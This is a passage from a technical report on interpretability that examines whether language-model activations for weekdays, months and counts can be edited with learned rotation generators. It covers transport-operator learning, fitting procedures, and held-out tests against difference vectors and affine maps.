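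Subspaces transferred poorly between text and images. For the same operation, a subspace borrowed from the other setting recovered 53.2% of the native subspace's effect. A fitted rotation Q and a single scale α were then used to map the change in one setting to the matching change in the other. Rotation alone raised recovery to 71.8%, and rotation with scaling raised it to 91.4% on held-out expressions. An unrestricted matrix reached 96.3%, so most of the relationship is a rotation and a change of size.

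Q translates between two codes for the same number, and it can also translate a generator. If A moves the number in text coordinates, measured from the centre of that code, then QAQᵀ moves it in image coordinates. The scale α cancels in this product, but it would multiply a difference vector. For text to images α was about 0.65, so reusing a text difference vector without rescaling would overshoot even after the rotation.

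The periods transfer less well between models than the rotations do. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 11 directions of the subspace that align best with Fourier waves recovered 84% of the full effect, but in Gemma4-12B-it they recovered only 23%. A helix generator would therefore miss most of Gemma's number representation at this layer. Because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, the effect of an edit also may not appear in the next token. Juan and colleagues isolated 13 of the 22 dimensions, which have almost no influence on the next digit. For two numbers with the same first digit, swapping these dimensions left that digit unchanged and changed the second digit to the target's in 77.6% of cases. Tests of count edits on such a model should therefore let it write the whole number.

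### Why text statistics produce circles

A circle or helix could come from the text rather than from anything the model does with it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words appear near each other. If P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies, the relevant quantity is approximately

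M_ij = log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) ).

In Wikipedia, this value for two months depends mostly on the interval between them, so it is roughly the same for January and March as for June and August. Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn one fixed vector per word. If the vectors have enough dimensions, their inner products approximate M.

If M depends only on the interval between months around the calendar, then the month vectors listed from January to December have the same pairwise inner products as the vectors listed from February around to January. Two lists with the same inner products are always related by an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. So a single matrix moves every month to the next, although nobody trained the vectors for this purpose.

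Karkada and colleagues also derive the vectors' coordinates along the principal components, which are sine and cosine waves that repeat once a year, twice a year and so on. Each wave's amplitude is proportional to the square root of a Fourier coefficient of M. When M falls off exponentially with the interval, as it approximately does for months, the slowest wave is the largest, so plots of the first two components show a circle.

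A complete edit must also change the remaining waves. The same calculation for seven evenly spaced days gives three planes, which a one-day step turns by 51.4°, 102.9° and 154.3°. With an exponential fall-off, the first plane holds at most about 66% of the variation among the days. If a generator rotates only that plane to change Monday to Tuesday, about a third or more of the signal still encodes Monday. The 66% figure follows from the assumed fall-off, and measured activations may differ.

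For years, which have a beginning and an end, the theory predicts an open curve whose coordinates are, up to constants, sin(k₁x), cos(k₂x), sin(k₃x) and so on, where x is the position in time, scaled to run from −1 to 1. The frequencies aren't whole multiples of one another. If the fall-off distance equals half the length of the range, the theory's equations give k₁ ≈ 2.03 and k₂ ≈ 3.29. Shifting sin(k₁x) along the sequence requires cos(k₁x), which isn't one of the coordinates. So no matrix that acts on only a few leading components can move the whole curve by a constant step, even if the text statistics are perfectly regular. A generator for years can still be a good approximation, most likely over short ranges away from the ends.

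Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions closely matched word embeddings and the activations of large language models. They also deleted all data on how often months occur together from the Wikipedia statistics. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which is ambiguous), because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry enough information to place them.

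None of this shows that a language model applies a rotation. Word2vec has the circle, and it stores fixed vectors without computing dates. GPT-2 has the circle too, but Engels and colleagues report that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, where guessing would give about 7 and 12. The statistics explain why an orthogonal matrix can fit the activations well, whether or not any layer of the model applies that matrix.

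### Base-10 addition behind a visible circle

Llama-3.1-8B doesn't do the addition on the circle. For questions such as "what month is six months after August?", Feucht and colleagues looked for circles at the word "August" and at the final token, where the model combines the month with the offset in layer 18. At "August" they found a circle at every stage of the network. At the final token they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer itself became available.

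At layer 18, they found ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they moved the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into questions about months, the model answered February. In each of the three cyclic tasks (months, weekdays and hours), such transplants gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months they were about as accurate as the model is without them. They also made transplants in the other direction, from month questions into addition prompts. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, as it did for twenty months after October (20 + 10 = 30), the correct sum appeared in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

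The sums use waves similar to those of the number helix, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues learned these waves from addition prompts alone, then used them to steer answers to the questions about months, weekdays and hours. For each period, they measured the activation's radius in the plane and set its angle to that of a new sum. This is the helix edit in the previous table, except that they had to multiply the radius by 10. The edit shifted the answers towards the intended ones. A pure rotation keeps the radius fixed, so it may be too weak to override other information about the sum in the activation.

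The layer-18 MLP's contribution to addition comes mostly from 28 of its neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP left it at 86%. The model uses the same neurons for all the tasks. Each neuron writes mainly to the plane of a single period, and the combined output of neurons that share a period points to the angle of the sum.

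The two token positions therefore imply different generators for the same calendar. A step of +7 days is a full turn at the weekday token, but at the final token in layer 18 it rotates the period-10 plane by 252° and the period-5 plane by 144°, and reverses the sign of the period-2 coordinate. Fitting the weekday circle at the final token would therefore assume a period that the activations there don't have.

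This doesn't contradict the weekday edits of Engels and colleagues, who changed the day at its own token before the model had added anything. A circle can store the day mentioned in the question while the arithmetic happens elsewhere in a different representation. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and only questions that count forwards. They also don't establish how the model turns 14 into February, so that step could still involve a rotation.

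## Learning a dictionary of operators from pairs

Writing down the helix generator requires first finding the helix. When the arrangement of the activations is unknown, a method has to learn the generator from the pairs. Most methods that do this go back to Culpepper and Olshausen, who learned a dictionary of generators they called transport operators. The evidence that such methods work comes from images, motion-capture recordings and small synthetic problems, not from language models.

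### What each term of the objective does

Let x and x′ be the two members of a pair. The method minimises the following quantity, added up over the pairs:

½‖x′ − exp(Σ cₘAₘ)x‖² + (γ/2) Σ‖Aₘ‖² + ζ Σ|cₘ|

Every pair uses the same M matrices, A₁ to A_M, but has its own coefficients, c₁ to c_M. The squared norm ‖Aₘ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Aₘ, and the researcher chooses the positive numbers γ and ζ. Connor and Rozell derive the formula from a probabilistic model with Gaussian noise on x′, a Gaussian prior on the matrices and a prior that favours zero on the coefficients.

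The squared error measures how far the transformed x is from x′. Minimizing this error alone constrains the dictionary too little, because with enough matrices each pair can have its own transformation.

The sparsity penalty, ζ Σ|cₘ|, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A coefficient moves away from zero only if the squared-error term falls by more than ζ per unit of change, so a matrix that helps only slightly stays unused. This tends to make the matrices' effects more distinct, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them matches the date or the count.

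The size penalty, (γ/2) Σ‖Aₘ‖², removes unused matrices and stops the others from growing without limit. A matrix that no pair uses gets no gradient from the data, so the penalty shrinks it a little at every update. A researcher can therefore start with more matrices than necessary and see how many remain. The penalty also limits growth because doubling Aₘ and halving its coefficient leaves the transformation unchanged but lowers the sparsity penalty. Without the size penalty, the fit could keep reducing the loss by making the matrices larger and their coefficients smaller.

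The balance between the two penalties sets the unit of the coefficients. If there is one operator A of size a, and every pair needs the product cA to have size s, then the coefficient c is s/a. The penalties add up to (γ/2)a² + ζs/a, which is smallest when a³ = ζs/γ. For one-day steps on an evenly spaced weekday circle, s is (2π/7)√2, or about 1.27. With the values that Connor and Rozell used for images of digits (ζ = 0.01 and γ = 0.00008), a is about 5.4. The learned matrix would be 4.3 times the one-day generator, and a day would have a coefficient of 0.23. A different ζ would change both numbers without changing any edit, so a coefficient learned from unlabelled pairs can't be read as a number of days.

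### Alternating between coefficients and matrices

The matrices and coefficients are hard to find together, so the algorithm alternates:

1. Draw a batch of pairs.
2. Hold the matrices fixed and find the coefficients that minimise the objective for each pair.
3. Hold those coefficients fixed and move each matrix a small step downhill.
4. Repeat with a new batch until the error and the sizes of the matrices level off.

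For one operator with coefficient t, write e = exp(tA)x − x′ for the error. The gradient of the squared-error term with respect to A is

t ∫₀¹ [exp((1−s)tAᵀ)e] [exp(stA)x]ᵀ ds.

For very small t, this is close to t e xᵀ, as in ordinary linear regression. For larger t, the integral adds up contributions from the whole path between x and its transformed version. Sohl-Dickstein, Wang and Olshausen (2010), in *An unsupervised algorithm for learning Lie group transformations*, note that Culpepper and Olshausen's version needs a compute-intensive eigendecomposition for each sample at every step, though later versions are much faster.

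The search for coefficients can stall because, as Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors also note, the problem is highly non-convex and has many local minima. This can happen even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose the weekdays occupy three planes that turn by 51.4°, 102.9° and 154.3° per day, all three carry equal weight, and the dictionary contains exactly the right generator. If the coefficient is wrong by δ days, the squared error is proportional to

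3 − cos θ − cos 2θ − cos 3θ, where θ = 2πδ/7.

This function is zero at the right step but has false minima about 2.5 days away on either side. A downhill search that starts more than about 1.4 days from the right step ends in one of them. If starting points were spread evenly over the week, only about 41% of searches would succeed. The false minima disappear if the slowest plane dominates, for example with weights of 66%, 20% and 14%.

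The usual remedy is to search from several random starting points and keep the best result. In the equal-weight example, ten starts would all fail only about 0.5% of the time. But larger steps make the search harder. Connor, Olshausen and Rozell (2023), in *Learning Internal Representations of 3D Transformations from 2D Projected Inputs*, used the true rotation operators to infer the rotation and depth of moving points from flat projections. Their depth estimates were best when the object turned by 1° to 2° between frames and got worse above 5°, even with restarts. The 5° limit doesn't transfer directly, because that problem has unknown depths as well as unknown coefficients, but a weekday step of 51.4° is about ten times as large.

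The updates to the matrices can also go wrong. Connor, Fallah and Rozell (2021), in *Learning Identity-Preserving Transformations on Data Manifolds*, give practical advice that amounts to the following:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| All matrices shrink towards zero | γ too large | Lower γ |
| All coefficients are zero | ζ too large | Lower ζ |
| Every pair uses every matrix | ζ too small | Raise ζ |
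| Matrices grow until the objective overflows | Sparsity penalty outweighs size penalty | Lower ζ or raise γ |
| Many updates increase the error | Learning rate too large, or poor γ and ζ | Lower the learning rate first |

They also count a run as a failure if most operators produce paths that grow without bound, which can happen when a matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. In their experiments γ ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and ζ from 0.005 to 2, so a setting that works in one experiment may not work in another. Inference worked best when the entries of the vectors were roughly between −1 and 1, so they rescaled the vectors first. Connor, Olshausen and Rozell accepted an update only if it lowered the objective, and otherwise reduced the learning rate.

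### Fitting one generator when the steps are known

Counterfactual prompts remove half of this problem. If only the date changes, and the step t is known for each pair, then t takes the place of the coefficient and the objective becomes

½‖h_b − exp(tA)h_a‖² + (γ/2)‖A‖².

Labelled pairs remove the need to search for coefficients, so the fit avoids the restarts and false minima of that search. Without labels, even a single generator would require 5,040 unknown coefficients, one for each day pair in the prompt grid. The sparsity penalty is also unnecessary because the coefficients are already known. The labels also fix the scale and sign of A, so that exp(A) represents a shift of one day forward.

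The size penalty now matters much less. It keeps A small in directions where the pairs contain little information and pulls the fitted rotation slightly towards zero. On a circle of radius 1, with γ = 0.00008, it reduces a rotation of 51.4° by less than 0.01°.

The objective is still not convex in A, so the starting point and the labels matter. Suppose the true rotation is 51.4° per day and the search starts from A = 0. A pair labelled +6 days has a true rotation of 308.6°, which is equivalent to −51.4°, so its gradient rotates the fit backwards. Labelling the same pair −1 gives a gradient in the right direction. Weekday steps should therefore run from −3 to +3, at least at positions where seven days make a full turn.

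The one-day pairs alone give a good starting value for A. Linear regression on them gives a matrix T that carries each day to the next, and A can start as the matrix logarithm of T, a matrix whose exponential is T. Noise can leave T without a real logarithm, in which case A can start from the first-order fit, which regresses (h_b − h_a)/t on h_a. With pairs in the forward direction only, this fit is poor for weekdays, because its exponential turns the slowest plane by 44.8° and shrinks it by 31%. Listing each pair in both directions removes the shrinkage, but the plane that should turn by 154.3° a day still starts at only 24.9°. Gradient descent on the one-day pairs can correct this angle, but two-day pairs would push it in the wrong direction, so it makes sense to fit the short steps first and add the longer ones once the error is small.

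The procedure for activations works in a k-dimensional subspace and uses the constant coordinate that allows a centre of rotation other than zero.

```
INPUT
  h[p]       activation for each fitting prompt p (one layer, one position)
  pairs      list of (a, b, t), with each pair in both directions
  k, γ, η    subspace size, size penalty, learning rate

PREPARE
  μ    ← mean of h over the fitting prompts
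  U    ← k leading directions of the differences h[b] − h[a]
  r    ← root-mean-square entry of Uᵀ(h[p] − μ)
  z[p] ← (Uᵀ(h[p] − μ) / r, 1)

START
  T ← least-squares matrix with z[b] ≈ T z[a], using pairs with t = 1
  A ← log T if it is real, otherwise the first-order fit

FIT
  for longest = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    repeat:
      B    ← random batch of pairs with |t| ≤ longest
      L(A) = mean over B of ½‖z[b] − exp(tA) z[a]‖²  +  (γ/2)‖A‖²
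      A′   ← A − η · gradient of L at A, with the last row kept at zero
      if L(A′) < L(A):  A ← A′
      otherwise:        η ← η / 2
    until the error on the validation templates stops falling

EDIT activation h by the amount t
  z ← (Uᵀ(h − μ) / r, 1)
  h ← h + r · U · (first k entries of exp(tA) z − z)
```

With k = 6, which is enough for the seven weekday centroids, A has only 42 free entries. The edit changes h only within the subspace. The validation templates, used to decide when to stop, must be separate from the final test templates.

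Known steps can still be wrong, as the uneven spacing of weekdays and character counts suggests. A compromise is to give each value v its own position s(v) and set t = s(b) − s(a). For the counts from two to thirteen, this adds ten unknowns once the two ends are fixed, compared with 66 for a free coefficient for every pair. Steps still add up correctly, since the step from 3 to 5 plus the step from 5 to 9 equals the step from 3 to 9. However, a count left out of the fit has no position, so it can't be used as a test. A fixed formula for s(v), such as the logarithm of the count, avoids this problem.

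Vision research has used partial labels of other kinds. Connor, Olshausen and Rozell assumed constant speed over a run of frames, so they could use one set of coefficients c for the whole run and nc for frames n apart. Ibrahim, Bouchacourt and Morcos (2022), in *Robust Self-Supervised Learning with Lie Groups*, used a small network to predict the coefficients from both images and the number of frames between them. Their objective penalised large coefficients more strongly for frames that were close together.

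### An autoencoder adjusted to suit its operators

Connor and Rozell first trained an autoencoder on the data, then froze it and fitted transport operators to pairs of its codes, and finally trained the autoencoder and the operators together. The last phase reduced both the reconstruction error and the operators' error, so the codes could move to places where the operators fitted better.

A small demonstration used 20-dimensional points from two concentric circles. The fit started with four operators, reduced three almost to zero, and kept one that rotated the codes. Joint training then made the encoded circles visibly rounder.

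The results on handwritten digits are more relevant to language models, because Connor and Rozell report them for both the frozen and the adjusted autoencoder. Each pair contained the same digit at two angles 6° apart, and one operator became much larger than the rest. With the autoencoder frozen, applying this operator repeatedly turned a digit by about 45°, or seven or eight times the angle between paired images, before its appearance changed significantly. After joint training, the operator could turn digits through the full 360° with only small changes in appearance.

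Freezing doesn't always cause failure. For recordings of a person walking, Connor and Rozell encoded 50 measurements in five dimensions and paired frames five apart. Three of ten operators remained, and each produced a continuous walk with a slightly different speed and style, without joint training. Starting from a standing pose, a learned path matched the real movement for several cycles, while a straight line in the same code soon levelled off at a meaningless value. Most of the remaining error came from walking at slightly the wrong speed. Perhaps a matrix could already describe how the walking codes moved but not how the digit codes did, though the experiments don't test this.

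Connor, Fallah and Rozell later learned operators without labelled transformations by pairing each image with one that a pretrained classifier represented similarly. On photographs of faces, the learned operators changed hair colour, skin tone and smiles. They also found that an operator may preserve the class of only some inputs. For example, an operator that curved the bottom of a digit worked for 3, 5 and 6 but made a 1 look like an 8.

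They trained a digit classifier on ten examples per class, and it reached 81.5% accuracy without any added images. Adding images made by applying the operators the same way everywhere lowered accuracy to 70.4%. Using a network to set how far each operator could go at each point raised it to 93.6%. A date generator applied uniformly could have the same problem in sentences that suit some weekdays better than others.

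### A convex start for gradient descent

Hashimoto, Duchi and Liang (2017), in *Unsupervised Transformation Learning via Convex Relaxations*, took on the local minima directly, and they did it without training an encoder. They replaced the exponential with its first-order term, so the difference between an image and its nearest neighbour became

x̄ᵢ − xᵢ ≈ Σ tᵢₖAₖxᵢ.

This still multiplies unknown strengths by unknown matrices, so they gave each pair a single matrix Zᵢ = Σ tᵢₖAₖ. With K transformations, the table that has each Zᵢ as a row has rank K. A limit on rank isn't convex, so they replaced it with a penalty on the table's trace norm, the sum of its singular values. That version is convex, but the table has d² columns for data of width d, which was too large even for their smallest experiment. They made the problem smaller by writing each Zᵢ as a weighted sum of matrices (x̄ⱼ − xⱼ)xⱼᵀ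 from a sample of the pairs.

The recovery tests used sets of 50 face images, shrunk to 18 × 18 pixels and shifted sideways by a known transformation. Gradient descent on the original problem often got stuck in local minima, even with restarts, and the convex method alone was not accurate enough. Starting gradient descent from the convex solution gave the same low error on every set. On 20,000 handwritten digits, the method took ten minutes to fit five transformations, including ones that changed line thickness and loop size. On faces reduced to 1,000 dimensions, it found a transformation that added a smile.

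With labelled steps and a single factor, the first-order problem is already convex, because it is the linear regression that the pseudocode uses as its fallback start. For activations, the more useful lesson is to begin with an easy approximate fit and then refine it by gradient descent. The approximation itself suits activations less well, because Hashimoto and his co-authors justify it by pairing near neighbours, and the activations for Monday and Tuesday may be far apart.

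### A network that predicts the step

In *Learning Lie Group Symmetry Transformations with Neural Networks*, Gabel, Klein and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the unknown step t from both images in a pair. All pairs in the dataset shared a single generator. They used handwritten digits that were either rotated or shifted in one direction, by amounts drawn from distributions with several peaks.

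Each image had 784 pixels, but the generator had only six adjustable numbers, which covered translation, rotation, scaling and the other affine changes of a flat image. The network had far more parameters, so training updated the six numbers about ten times for every update of the network. Within a few hundred steps, the six numbers approached their true values for both kinds of movement.

In a second model, Gabel and colleagues applied the generator to the 25-dimensional code of an autoencoder. This recovered the number of peaks in the distribution of steps, up to an unknown scale. They warn that the generator in the code need not belong to the same group of transformations as the one acting on the pixels. A good fit in a learned code can therefore give the right spread of steps without identifying the transformation.

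A researcher who already knows the steps doesn't need such a network to fit a generator, but could use the idea to check the labels. After fitting A with labelled steps, the researcher can find the value of t that best fits each unseen pair. If the best value for one-day pairs is 0.9 in some sentences and 1.4 in others, there is real variation that the label doesn't capture.

### What changes when the language model stays fixed

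Connor and Rozell could change the encoder until its codes suited the operators. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their encoder and operators jointly from the start, and Connor, Canal and Rozell (2021) did the same in *Variational Autoencoder with Learned Latent Structure*. Changing the encoder is reasonable when the aim is to generate images or recognise objects. But in an interpretability study, we want to know how an existing language model represents dates, and retraining the model to make dates rotate would change what we are studying. The fairest comparison among the digit results is therefore the 45° from the frozen autoencoder rather than the 360° after joint training.

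The researcher can still choose the layer, token position, prompts and subspace. An invertible linear change of coordinates would not help further, because every generator in the new coordinates has an equivalent in the old ones. If no matrix can generate movement along a curve in one set of coordinates, none can in the other. A nonlinear autoencoder trained on the recorded activations could bend the curve into a shape that a matrix can follow, without changing the language model. But an encoder with enough freedom could arrange the days of the week around a circle in alphabetical order as easily as in calendar order. The generator would then describe the encoder's code, and the decoder would have to turn each edited code back into an activation that the language model can use.

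The six-number generator of Gabel and colleagues doesn't carry over to activations either. They knew pixels lie on a grid and could list the ways a flat picture can move. An activation's coordinates have no comparable layout, so any restriction on A has to come from measurements, such as a circle that someone has already found in the activations.

A trainable encoder can reduce the error by giving both members of a pair the same code, so that the identity fits perfectly. Ibrahim and colleagues added a term to their objective to prevent this collapse. It cannot happen in a frozen language model, because the activations for Monday and Wednesday are fixed.

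### The search for work on language models

Two searches of arXiv for work from 2025 onward found no paper that fits a dictionary of linear transport operators to a language model's activations. That is weak evidence that none exists, because relevant work could have appeared elsewhere or used different terms.

Several recent papers use similar methods. *Learning Lie Group Generators from Trajectories* (2025) trains a network to recover a generator from synthetic sequences of transformation matrices, whereas a counterfactual pair provides only one vector before the change and one after it. *LieAugmenter* (2025) learns a set of generators to make extra training examples for another network. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* also makes altered inputs by exponentiating generators with random coefficients.

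The most similar method for language-model activations is *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which learns a flow. A network takes the current activation, the time t and a short description of a concept, and outputs a velocity. The method follows that velocity in N small steps and puts the result back into the frozen model. If the velocity were always Ah, the result would approximate exp(tA)h, and a constant velocity would give an ordinary steering vector.

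The learned velocity can depend nonlinearly on the activation, so a flow could follow curves that no matrix can. The velocity can also change with t, in which case successive edits need not add up as a generator's do. *Beyond Steering Vector* also aims for fluent text that shows the described concept, while a date generator has to match the activation that the model produces for a particular other day.

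## Comparing a generator with simpler maps on held-out pairs

A generator can reproduce its training pairs well and still be the wrong description. A fixed vector might do as well with far fewer parameters, or a separate matrix for each step might do much better. Fitting all three to the same pairs and comparing their predictions on held-out pairs tests both possibilities.

### Four maps and their sizes

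Let z be an activation's coordinates in a k-dimensional subspace, measured from the mean. Each map below predicts the activation t steps away.

| Map | Prediction for step t | Numbers to fit | Total for six steps at k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vector | z + vₜ | k per step | 36 |
| Orthogonal map | Qₜz + bₜ | k(k−1)/2 + k per step | 126 |
| Affine map | Mₜz + bₜ | k² + k per step | 252 |
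| Generator | first k entries of exp(tA)(z, 1) | k² + k in all | 42 |

The six steps are shifts of −3 to +3 days, excluding zero. At a width of 4,096, a single step requires 4,096 parameters for a difference vector, 8.4 million for an orthogonal map and 16.8 million for an affine map.

The best orthogonal map has a closed form, the Procrustes solution. Let x and y be the two members of a pair, each measured from the mean of its own group. Because Q preserves lengths,

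‖y − Qx‖² = ‖y‖² + ‖x‖² − 2yᵀQx,

so only the last term depends on Q. Add up the products yxᵀ over all pairs to get a matrix C, and take its singular value decomposition, C = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The sum of yᵀQx is largest at Q = UVᵀ, which is therefore the answer, though it isn't unique when the pairs leave some directions uncovered. If Q has determinant −1, and so has no real generator, changing the sign of the last column of U gives the best pure rotation.

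Every exp(tA) is itself an affine map, so without penalties a generator can never have lower training error than separately fitted affine maps. The generator's advantage is that its maps compose. The same 42 numbers determine every step, so the three-day map equals the one-day map followed by the two-day map. Separately fitted affine maps, orthogonal maps and difference vectors are not constrained to compose in this way.

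Two maps closely related to the generator also compose. One is a single vector v, applied as tv, which is the special generator described earlier and the obvious baseline for counts. The other is a single matrix M, applied as M, M², M³ and so on. For whole steps, M makes the same kind of prediction as exp(A), so composition tests can't distinguish them, and only tests of intermediate values could.

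### Perfect fits that don't compose

Suppose activations for the counts 2, 3, 4 and 5 lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4. The training set contains two pairs with a step of +1 (2 to 3 and 3 to 4) and two with a step of +2 (2 to 4 and 3 to 5). Two pairs fix an affine map on a line exactly:

- Step +1: x → 2x + 1, which sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 3.
- Step +2: x → x + 3, which sends 0 to 3 and 1 to 4.

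Both maps have zero training error, but applying the first map twice gives x → 4x + 3, which isn't the second map. For comparison, a very simple generator adds 1.5 for each count.

| Edit | True position | Separate affine maps | Add 1.5 per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 (trained) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 to 4 (trained) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 to 4 (trained) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 to 5 (trained) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
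| 4 to 5 (held out) | 4 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 2 to 5, by +1 then +2 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 to 5, by +2 then +1 | 4 | 7 | 4.5 |

With the separate maps, the prediction for +3 depends on which map is applied first. The generator misses two training pairs by 0.5, but it gives a single prediction for +3 and comes much closer on the held-out pair. No generator could fit all four training pairs exactly, because its two-step map must be the square of its one-step map.

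The failure appears only because the pair from 4 to 5 was missing from the fit. A +1 map that matched every one-step pair exactly would also reproduce every longer step when applied repeatedly to those same activations, even if it were wrong on all others. Composition tests therefore need starting activations that were not in the fit.

### Tests on pairs left out of the fit

| Test | Leave out of the fit | Prediction to check |
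|---|---|---|
| Unseen templates | All prompts from several templates | exp(tA) carries each activation to its partner |
| Unseen values | All pairs that include Thursday | exp(A) carries Wednesday to Thursday |
| Unseen steps | All steps except +1 | exp(3A) carries Monday to Thursday |
| Return to the start | All pairs that cross from Sunday to Monday | exp(7A) leaves the activation unchanged |
| Shuffled order | Nothing, but relabel the values at random | The fit becomes much worse |

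A useful score for most of these tests is the share of the change that the map explains:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the map) / (squared error of leaving the activation unchanged).

On this measure, predicting no change scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses it. Cosine similarity is more popular but can make a weak map look good. For example, *Rotate2Think* (Sharma, Pal and Zouaq, 2026) fitted a Procrustes rotation from a model's average activation over a question to its average activation over the reasoning it then wrote. The predictions had a cosine similarity above 0.96 with the real vectors. But the question vectors and the reasoning vectors each had a similarity of about 0.93 with their own group's average, so predicting the average reasoning vector for every question would have scored almost as well.

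For unseen templates, the most important comparison is with the difference vector, because only the generator rotates what the sentence adds to the weekday plane. If the difference vector for each step performs better on new sentences, the generator has learned little beyond the centroids.

Leaving out Thursday removes 12 of the 42 ordered pairs of days. A map fitted to the remaining pairs can predict only the part of Thursday's activation that lies in the span of the other days' activations, so it makes sense to score the prediction within that span. A second check is whether the predicted activation is closer to the Thursday centroid than to the Wednesday and Friday centroids.

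Testing on step sizes not used in fitting exposes small errors, because they build up with each step. A fit that turns 2° too little per day is 6° off after three days and 14° off after seven. One that shrinks activations by 5% a day loses about 30% of their length in a week. On the +3 pairs, an affine map fitted directly to other +3 pairs gives a rough ceiling on performance, and adding three times the average one-step difference gives a floor. For weekdays, adding that difference changes the activation very little, since the seven steps around the week cancel. For counts, the floor may be hard to beat.

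Returning to the start after a full week is an informative test only if the training pairs don't already cover the whole week. When they include Sunday to Monday as a step of +1, a good fit to the one-day pairs returns to the start automatically. The matrix A = 0 also returns every activation to its start, so the test counts only alongside a good one-day score. It doesn't apply at the final token of a date question, where Llama-3.1-8B represents an ordinary sum.

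With k = 6, the shuffle test cannot distinguish the true order of the days from a wrong one when the fit uses only their seven centroids. An affine map in six dimensions can send seven centroids in general position to any seven targets, so it can send each day to the next in any order and return to the start after seven moves. Each of these maps also has a real generator, so a wrong order fits as well as the true one. The test has some power in a plane. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle, the best affine map for a shuffled order explains about a third of the variance on average, compared with all of it for the true order.

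Some shuffles should also succeed. The order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday moves forward two days at each step, so a rotation fits it perfectly. Of the 720 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, six have a constant step, including the true order and its reverse. The researcher should remove these six from the controls. For counts, reversing the order only changes the sign of A.

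### How much of a prompt's effect each map explains

Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared a similar set of maps on trained models, though their pairs differ in the instruction and not in a date or count. They gave a model the same text or image with two different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. They then fitted five maps from one question's activations to the other's:

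1. A difference vector.
2. An orthogonal map with one overall scale.
3. An orthogonal map with a separate scale for each coordinate.
4. An affine map, fitted by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large entries).
5. A small neural network with 512 hidden units.

The study covered three language models, three models that also take images, and six datasets of 1,000 to 1,920 items. The researchers fitted each map on four fifths of the items and tested it on the rest.

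The difference vector explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. The affine map added the next most, followed by the orthogonal map, while the separate scales and the neural network added little. This ranking held for all six kinds of question pair. When the researchers reworded the target question for Llama-3-8B, maps fitted with the new wording predicted the original activations almost as well, except in the earliest layers. The maps transferred less well to another dataset. In particular, the vector fitted on emotional stories explained much less of the change in deep layers on passages in different writing styles.

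Explained variance understates what the larger maps do. A difference vector moves every activation by the same amount, and an orthogonal map with one scale changes all distances by the same factor, so neither can change which texts lie close together. But the emotion question rearranges the texts by emotion, and the affine map was the first to come close to reproducing that arrangement.

The researchers also replaced the activation at one layer with each map's prediction and let the model continue. In seven of their published examples, LLaVA-OneVision-7B was asked whether an image contained people, and the inserted activation was meant to make it count them instead. A map succeeds if the model gives the same answer as it does with the real activation from the counting question. The difference vector succeeded on four of the images, the orthogonal map on six and the affine map on all seven.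 On five images with Qwen3-VL-8B, the same maps succeeded on zero, two and five. These examples are illustrations, not a random sample, but averages over the models and datasets also improve as the maps become less constrained.

This result is encouraging for generators because a single affine map can reproduce most of an edit on unseen inputs, even though each fit to the emotional stories used only about 1,536 items and Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates. However, the question pairs can't test whether steps compose or return to the start, because a change from one question to another has no size. For example, no question lies two steps from "What topic is this?"

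### Whether one map can serve every input

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept: w.") and into five others that each bring out one aspect of the concept, such as "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of w." For each word, they measured how the activation at that word changed from the neutral prompt to each of the others. They repeated this in 23 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

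The words moved in different directions, and the leading direction explained only 7.3% to 14.6% of the variation in their movements. The differences were partly systematic. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and concrete words, such as names of objects, stayed closer to the average direction than abstract words did. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues list these correlations, they were modest, between −0.21 and −0.41 for concreteness and between −0.22 and −0.32 for the number of close neighbours.

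A shared vector still captures a good part of the movement. The reported spread corresponds to a typical angle of 38° to 50° between one word's movement and the average, compared with about 90° for unrelated directions. The prompts also differ in length, which could add a common component unrelated to meaning.

The result is clear evidence against a single difference vector for all inputs, but less clear evidence against a single matrix. An affine map moves z by (M − I)z + b, which depends on z, so different words should move differently under it too. Ruling out a single matrix would require fitting one to some of the words and showing that it fails on the others.

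One response to such variation is to let the rotation depend on the input. Freenor and Alvarez (2026), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, do this for sentence embeddings, the single vectors that an encoder produces for a whole sentence. Their method, RISE, treats negation, politeness and conditionality as movements on a sphere, because these embeddings have length 1. It works in three steps:

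1. For each neutral sentence n and its edited version v, find the direction and distance of the shortest path from n to v along the sphere.
2. Rotate the picture so that n lands on a fixed reference point, and average the resulting movements over all training pairs. The average, p, is the prototype.
3. For a new sentence, undo its own rotation to bring p back, then move that far along the sphere.

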